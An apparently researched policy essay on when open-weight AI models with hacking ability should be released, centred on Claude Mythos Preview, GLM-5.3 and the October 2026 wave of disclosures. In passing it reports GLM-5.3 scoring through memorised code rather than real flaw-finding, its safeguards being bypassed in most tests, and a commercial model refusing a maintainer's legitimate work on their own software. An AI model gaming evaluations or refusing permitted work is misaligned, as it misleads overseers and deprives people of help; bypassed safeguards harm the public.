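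The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the laboratories would get the protection from competition law that they want in order to cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. The think tank mainly wants to win users from Chinese open models, and it complains that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so other companies can't plan around them.

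A schedule would help defenders plan too. It would also take some of the decision away from the developer, whose private benefit may differ from the public's. But evaluators would face pressure to pass a model that was due, and a fixed interval would match the date when risk falls below benefit only by luck. That mismatch may matter little, since the difference between months 8.8 and 12 in the earlier table is small. The more serious difficulty is finding models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the laboratories' best work. The Manhattan Institute thinks such models exist but concedes that the range may be narrow.

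### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft and Palantir. PPC Land gave the number as 77 when Anthropic replied three days later. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

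The signatories admit that developers can't control published weights, but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that open models let many teams look for flaws and fix them, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter lists other benefits that a delay would postpone: cheaper AI for small companies and public institutions, competition between suppliers, and control over one's own data.

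Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that his company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. In Anthropic's published response, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agrees with the letter about competition and customers' control. But he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says these would have to apply worldwide, including in China.

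Each position suits the commercial interests of some of its supporters. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI also depend on selling closed models, and both signed. Commercial interest is therefore a poor guide to who is right.

The letter is most convincing about defenders who can't use closed models when they need them, as happened to Hugging Face's staff after the July attack. But defenders can have a capable model on their own machines without it being released to the public. Commey suggests giving operators of critical infrastructure a vetted copy to keep behind their own security, or adding an emergency mode in which a hosted model accepts dangerous material from identified responders. These arrangements would work for a large hospital group but are less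 likely to reach a volunteer who maintains widely used software. Copies held by many organisations may also leak.

Commey also shows that withholding weights can delay defenders more than attackers. In his illustrative figures, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and a typical defender has a 50% chance. Publishing today therefore raises the defender's chance of having access a year from now by more than it raises the attacker's. But it raises opportunists' chance the most, because they have almost no other way to get such a model, so whether publishing helps overall depends on how much damage they would do.

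Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Landolt and colleagues' game supports Papadatos, since giving both sides the same model did little for the defender, but the game assumes that the defender is slower. Automatic software updates would reduce that disadvantage, while old hospital equipment would increase it.

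If defence takes years, as in Amodei's biological example, the monthly risk falls slowly, so the delay rule favours holding the release until a rival publishes. But if a rival is only a few months away, holding won't give defenders nearly enough time to finish. It would still spare people those months of risk, but the defensive work would have to continue long after N.

Delaying release also has drawbacks that are easy to miss when discussion focuses on attackers and defenders. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support giving defenders early access, but acknowledge that it slows useful and even lifesaving innovations, makes developers' claims about their models harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. An assessor should count avoiding these drawbacks as part of the monthly benefit of release. The drawbacks may vary between models,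 since holding back a specialised hacking model deprives hospitals and schools of much less than holding back a general one.

### Making the months useful

Ee and Kraprayoon compare delaying a release to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time to prepare but doesn't cure anyone. China kept COVID-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and few of its vulnerable elderly people took them, so many died when the restrictions ended. A developer could make the same mistake by holding back a model for six months while power companies and hospitals change nothing.

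They want governments to use the time in three ways. The first is to decide who needs help most, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and software that many systems depend on. The second is to turn models into tools that a water company or hospital can use, and test them on replicas of its systems. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment and software. The third is to send engineers to organisations that can't install these tools themselves.

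A developer or government that asks for a delay should be able to turn the aims of that delay into a list of tasks, each with an owner and a date. The list below is an invented example for a six-month hold on a model that is good at finding software flaws.

| Task | Owner | Finished when | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the 100 most widely used open-source packages for flaws | The developer and the packages' maintainers | Maintainers have confirmed or rejected every serious finding | Month 2 |
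| Write and test patches | The maintainers, with engineers paid by the developer | Every confirmed serious flaw has a tested patch | Month 4 |
| Install the patches at electricity and water companies | The companies, with help from a national security agency | 90% of affected systems run the new versions | Month 6 |
| Give hospitals a model for analysing attacks | A national security agency | Staff have used it successfully in an exercise | Month 5 |

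Distributing a finished patch takes up much of the time needed for patching. Landolt and colleagues assume that it takes 63 days to reach all users, based on how long software companies typically take to fix flaws. A 90-day hold would then leave only 27 days to find a flaw, write the patch and test it. Rushing the tests is risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

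The tasks also need measurable results, because announcements can look like progress. Commey describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026. It is meant to check flaws found with AI and pass them to the organisations that need to fix them. It had started to receive and rank reports, but the announcement gave no figures for how quickly flaws were fixed. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, notes that Google and OpenAI signed the July letter but did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance, which more than 30 companies formed three days later to build shared security tools. Signing a letter does not commit a company to a task, though companies can support defence without joining the alliance.

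If defenders miss a date, the developer must either publish while people are unprotected or extend the hold. Automatic extensions would remove the pressure that makes a deadline work. The software industry's compromise of 90 days and at most 30 more is a reasonable model, and following it would mean allowing one short extension for a named task that is nearly finished. If a rival publishes in the meantime, the developer has no further reason to hold the weights, but whoever owns the unfinished tasks should speed them up because attackers now have the capability too.

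## A worked case: Mythos-level hacking capability in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model because it was unusually good at hacking. Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of a model that Anthropic considers comparable. An assessor can use these public dates to estimate how much sooner the capability would have spread if Anthropic had published its model's weights.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, which gave the model only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in October that the company first had Mythos-class models in February. Anthropic made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. *Behold Mythos!* describes that launch, which paired Mythos 5 with Fable 5, a general-use version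 that limits what people can do with it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights on 28 August.

### Defining the Mythos level

Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos Preview suggest that the level should be based on the ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could find complex flaws, but that Anthropic worried most about its ability to turn them into the components of an attack and combine those components into a complete one.

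Setting the threshold at finding flaws would give a much earlier date for open models. SecureWorld's *Alert* cites tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal, which found in June that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting flaws. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores for both finding flaws (CyberGym) and exploiting them (ExploitBench and ExploitGym).

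| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 percentage points on CyberGym is well within chance for one run of 1,507 tasks, and all five models score within about 7 points of each other. On ExploitBench, the same models range from 24% to 78%. A lag calculated from CyberGym would be close to zero and would barely reflect the ability that worried Anthropic.

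It is also unclear which model Z.ai tested. The model card labels the Mythos column "Fable 5", while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* and other press reports call the model Mythos 5. If Z.ai ran the version with safeguards, and the safeguards lowered its scores, Mythos 5 is further ahead than the table shows.

Memorised code is another reason to distrust tests of how well models find flaws. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Presumably the planted flaw stands out when the model compares the altered code with the original. This would help much less with a real flaw that was already in the original. Irregular saw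 closed models do the same thing, so memory may inflate every model's scores without explaining why GLM-5.3 does well.

### Whether GLM-5.3 reached it

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with a model from June, but the Mythos level dates from April. Anthropic's comparison is more relevant because it used Mythos Preview itself. GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the counts as 50 and 56 out of 410. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a gap that small, but GLM-5.3's true success rate could also be as much as 6 percentage points lower.

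In its September assessment, CAISI mostly agreed with Anthropic. It put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times. Four months before 28 August is late April, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI rates GLM-5.3 lower, and its cyber index put the model six to seven months behind, as the section on measurement described. Counting back from 28 August gives a date between late January and late February, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from 16 October, when Epoch AI published the result, gives mid-March to mid-April, which could just include Mythos Preview.

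Some of this disagreement may come from the matching rule. An open model that falls within a large jump, like those AISI saw in April, is better than the closed models of February and worse than those of April. Matching it to the April models gives a lag of four or five months, and matching it to the February models gives six or seven. GLM-5.3 may well be such a model, since CAISI had already found GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from February, and GLM-5.3 is much better at building exploits.

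GLM-5.3 is probably further behind on long attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the two sets of attacks were not identical. Irregular first saw progress like GLM-5.3's in a closed model with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights.

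The exploit scores also need careful interpretation. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that a model can pass an ExploitBench milestone by using a different flaw from the one the task intended. Between 36% and 83% of successes used the intended flaw, depending on the model. Any working flaw would serve an attacker, but the score then doesn't measure the ability to exploit a given flaw.

The table shows how the choice of level and starting date changes the lag.

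| Level | C | R | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws about as well as Mythos Preview | 7 April | 16 June (GLM-5.2) | 2.3 months |
| Builds exploits about as often as Mythos Preview | 7 April | 28 August (GLM-5.3) | 4.7 months |
| The same, counted from Anthropic's first Mythos-class models | February | 28 August (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Builds exploits as well as Mythos 5 | June or earlier | GLM-5.3 falls short | Unknown |

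The third lag equals Epoch AI's only by coincidence. It is measured from when the capability first existed inside Anthropic, on the assumption that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. Epoch's figure is based on a lower estimate of GLM-5.3's capability. An assessor who used both the earlier starting date and the lower estimate would get a lag longer than seven months.

The second row seems to fit this question best. It uses the ability that led Anthropic to restrict the model, the only direct comparison with Mythos Preview, and the date when Anthropic could realistically have published.

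### What an open Mythos would have advanced

Because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview closed, the world without the release is the real one, and for once an assessor can look N up.

If GLM-5.3 reached the level, N is 28 August, and publishing Mythos Preview on 7 April would have brought the capability forward by 4.7 months. If GLM-5.3 fell short, N had not arrived by 16 October, when GLM-5.3 was the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, and the advance would be more than 6.3 months. If only the ability to find flaws matters, N would be the date of GLM-5.2's release in June, and the advance would be 2.3 months.

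These figures apply to people who can rent a cluster or use a third-party host. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Its full weights take up about 1,500 gigabytes, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). The smallest compressed version needs 217 gigabytes and loses a good deal of quality. A computer costing a little over €10,000 can barely load a medium-sized version. If Mythos Preview needs much more hardware than this, publishing it would have given people with modest budgets less of a head start.

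The larger uncertainty is whether the two worlds would have become the same on 28 August. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from further training. In the two months between GLM-5.2's release and GLM-5.3's announcement, this training more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score. Other developers could have trained an open Mythos further in the same way, and by August they might have had an open model well beyond Mythos Preview. Publishing in April would then have brought forward later capabilities as well.

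That history also matters for judging GLM-5.2. An assessor in June, testing the model as Z.ai published it, would have found it months behind at exploitation. But anyone with its weights and enough skill could in principle have trained it to GLM-5.3's level, though few could have managed it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the training needed more simulated workspaces than Z.ai's developers could build themselves, so they used AI agents to build them. Still, the capability may have become available to a well-funded state agency in June or soon after.

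GLM-5.3's own release needs a separate estimate of when another open developer would have matched it. Kimi K3 was far behind at building exploits, and at the end of October, two months after GLM-5.3's release, Irregular still described GLM-5.3's result as the best it had recorded for an open-weight model. The advance is therefore probably at least two months, and it could be much longer. Rivals' later models will be poor evidence of N because their developers can learn from GLM-5.3.

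### What defenders did with the time

The harm from releasing Mythos openly also depends on whether defenders used the months before 28 August to prepare. If they would have started only once the capability was widely available, an April release would mostly have moved the danger earlier.

Some of them clearly started early. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, so its monthly rate rose roughly fourteenfold.

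Mozilla is not typical, because it has a large security team and was one of the organisations with access. PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, is a less encouraging example. Researchers found two critical flaws in it only in October, half a year after Glasswing began, although people had suspected since 2004 that such attacks might be possible. In *Black October*, Sundararajan describes how volunteers did much of the work on patches.

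If work before wide availability went at half the pace of work after it, publishing in April would have added about 2.4 months of exposure. If the pace was the same, it would have added 4.7 months. Nobody has measured the pace across the software industry. Counting the flaws that partners found would not be enough to measure it, because users stay exposed until somebody writes a patch and they install it.

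Amodei said Anthropic had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" to gain this time. He was defending the company's record against a critic, so he had a reason to emphasize the sacrifice. His four months, from February to June, are the time until Anthropic offered Mythos-class models as a monitored service, not as open weights, so they measure something different from the 4.7 months above.

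### Z.ai's two-week hold

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to evaluate the model's safety and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI governance, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes him and reports that Z.ai kept the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* adds that the company offered to use one of its models to scan open-source projects for bugs.

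The safeguards did little. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them 64% to 100% of the time, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's hacking tasks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

Two weeks could have been more useful for fixing software. Z.ai and security teams in China had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. According to baeke.info's (2026) summary of the announcement, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them (about 2%) at launch and kept the rest under embargo. Reports disagree on how serious the flaws are. baeke.info counts 1,097 as medium to high severity, while Axios says over 1,000 are high or critical.

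Some of the 2,383 flaws may already have had a patch. For the rest, an embargo gives less protection once the weights are public, because other people can use the same model to search the same code. The flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years, but that is weak evidence that they will stay hidden when anyone can download a model that has already found them.

Maintainers would have had to handle 170 flaws a day to clear the list in the fourteen days before the weights came out on 28 August. The patches would still have had to reach users, which Landolt and colleagues assume takes 63 days. If Z.ai had reported every flaw on 14 August and applied the software industry's usual 90-day limit, maintainers would have had until 12 November, 76 days after the weights came out.

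Z.ai could probably have held GLM-5.3 back longer without a rival making the wait pointless, since no open model seems to have matched it at hacking by the end of October. Defenders would have been among those who lost out from a longer wait. Cornelißen mentions a commercial model that refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software. Vetted access could have helped people like this during the wait, provided Z.ai approved them quickly.

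At the invented $77 million a month from the earlier hacking example, a two-week delay avoids about $35 million of expected losses, while publishing Mythos Preview in April would have added about $360 million. These rough figures assume a constant monthly risk and leave out any benefit to defenders. A two-week delay avoids more if someone finishes important repairs during it, but Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved in that time.

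### Lambert's prediction

The release also tested predictions made in the spring. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of the warnings. On his podcast in April, Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities could be severe. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

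Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, disagreed a few weeks before the October disclosures. He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence of much change. He thought that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, security incidents would have clearly increased, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk" and the world would have been more or less fine.

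The first part of this claim is close to the time-shift view, and so is Brockman's wording. But moving a danger forward by 4.7 months can do a lot of damage if the monthly risk is high, so calling a release an acceleration does not show that it would have been fine. Lambert also has to show that the monthly risk was low, for which he relies on the quiet weeks after 28 August.

Those weeks are weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for almost five months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of bugs. Attackers with an open Mythos in April would have found those bugs still in place. We would also expect a quiet September if criminals need several months to build tools around a new model. And if Epoch AI is right that GLM-5.3 is well short of the April frontier, its release is even weaker evidence about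 the effects of an open Mythos.

However, the quiet weeks count against the most alarming predictions. Someone who expected attackers to cause widespread chaos within days of getting such a model should have become less confident by October, unless they also thought Glasswing had fixed most of the dangerous flaws, which the PHP flaws make hard to believe.

On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability without predicting collapse. His example was Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written in April that Mythos would cause chaos by giving attackers previously unknown exploits for nearly all software. Lambert thought any chaos so far had been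 confined to companies running large digital products.

### Exploits from unshipped fixes

Epoch AI published its most concrete evidence about GLM-5.3 the day before Lambert's post. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a security fix in its code before Mozilla ships the update to users. Until then, an attacker can work out from the fix what flaw it repairs and attack users who don't have the update.

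Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One exploit let a malicious website take files from a visitor's computer if the visitor simply opened the page. Lambert points out that an attacker would still need to set up such a website and get people to visit it, so the exploit is only one step in a crime.

Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and that its public models could also build some when Anthropic turned off their safeguards. The two studies count different things, so we can't use them to tell which model is better, but they do show that GLM-5.3 has given a useful part of this ability to people whom no developer can monitor or ban.

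This risk continues month after month, because every new security fix gives attackers another period in which to use it before it reaches users, and faster discovery of flaws means more fixes. Old flaws, by contrast, only have to be found and fixed once. The risk falls only if software makers shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Mozilla can do that for a browser that updates itself, but it is much harder for the makers of firewalls or hospital equipment.

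The study measures what a capable person could do with GLM-5.3, not how many people would try or how many victims they would reach.

### The October disclosures

Between 16 and 23 October, so many serious security problems became public that people began calling the month "Black October". They included the two PHP flaws (together known as PHP2Shell), a GitLab flaw with the highest possible severity score, and weak keys at eMudhra, whose certificates help browsers recognise genuine websites.

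A disclosure is not an attack, so this is not the harm that critics of open weights had predicted. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* likewise notes that the rising count of published flaws does not by itself show that successful attacks are rising. Many disclosures are good news, since somebody found the flaw and told the people who could fix it.

Defenders also found the PHP flaws with closed or in-house models. Sundararajan reports that the firm Calif used OpenAI's models as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and that Google's security company Wiz used its own models. GLM-5.3 had no reported role in the discovery.

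Details of the PHP flaws leaked before the patch was ready. In Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers*, Cloudflare's chief executive says his company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the public announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions. Many of these attempts were probably automatic scans, and far fewer succeeded.

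Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* gives the best account of what happened next. The table combines it with reports of two other campaigns, one from Hindustan Times and one from TVovermind's *AI Agent Swarms Are Hacking “Half The Internet” In “Black October” Phenomenon*.

| Incident | Reported attacks | Reported link to an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Widespread attempts; 24 firewalls taken over | None |
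| Flaws in Plex Media Server | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and other malware | None |
| GitLab flaw fixed on 21 October | None | None |
| eMudhra keys | No confirmed misuse | None |
| Attacks on South Korean finance | AI agents used against 16 banks and investment companies | Model not named |
| Attacks using the Cairn platform | More than 100 websites compromised | Open-source platform; model not named |

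Even the confirmed attacks are hard to attribute. Dream Research, which reported the 24 firewalls, found signs that the attacker used AI-assisted tools but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Cairn is open-source software that directs AI agents, and such software can often run closed models as well as open ones. TVovermind is an entertainment site repeating another company's findings, so its account deserves less weight than the others.

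Some incidents also happened too early to involve GLM-5.3. Axios reported on open-source AI agents attacking Taiwan's government in August, two weeks before Z.ai published the weights. The Daily Dot describes a compromise of a backup program's update servers that took place between April and July but became news in October. Counting incidents by headline date would wrongly include it.

Hacktron, which sells security services, offers a reason why open models may have played little part in the PHP attacks. Attackers must adapt the exploit to each target because computers running PHP arrange memory differently. When Hacktron tested this, leading closed models adapted the exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models it tried failed. This result fits Z.ai's own scores, in which GLM-5.3 trails most in the later stages of an attack. Hacktron expects the gap between open and closed models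 to narrow.

The lack of attacks traced to open models offers only limited reassurance, because public reports will tend to undercount attacks that use open weights. Z.ai can't see what people do with their own copies of GLM-5.3, and investigators may find only ordinary attack tools with no sign of which model wrote them. Hackers are certainly interested in open models. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards.

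Two months of public reports are thus consistent with either almost no added harm from GLM-5.3 or a moderate amount that nobody has traced. They fit less well with a sudden, very large increase. Total losses won't narrow this down quickly, because a single large theft can make up most of the total. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions, but as Lambert notes, that industry had a long history of thefts before AI models could help.

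A better test would be to watch for attacks that GLM-5.3 has made cheaper. Epoch AI's study suggests one, in which criminals use a software fix to attack users who haven't received it yet. If these attacks become much more common than they were before 28 August, and hit software that closed models' safeguards would have helped protect, open weights will probably be part of the explanation. Investigators could make the answer clearer by recording which model an attacker used whenever they recover the attacker's server.
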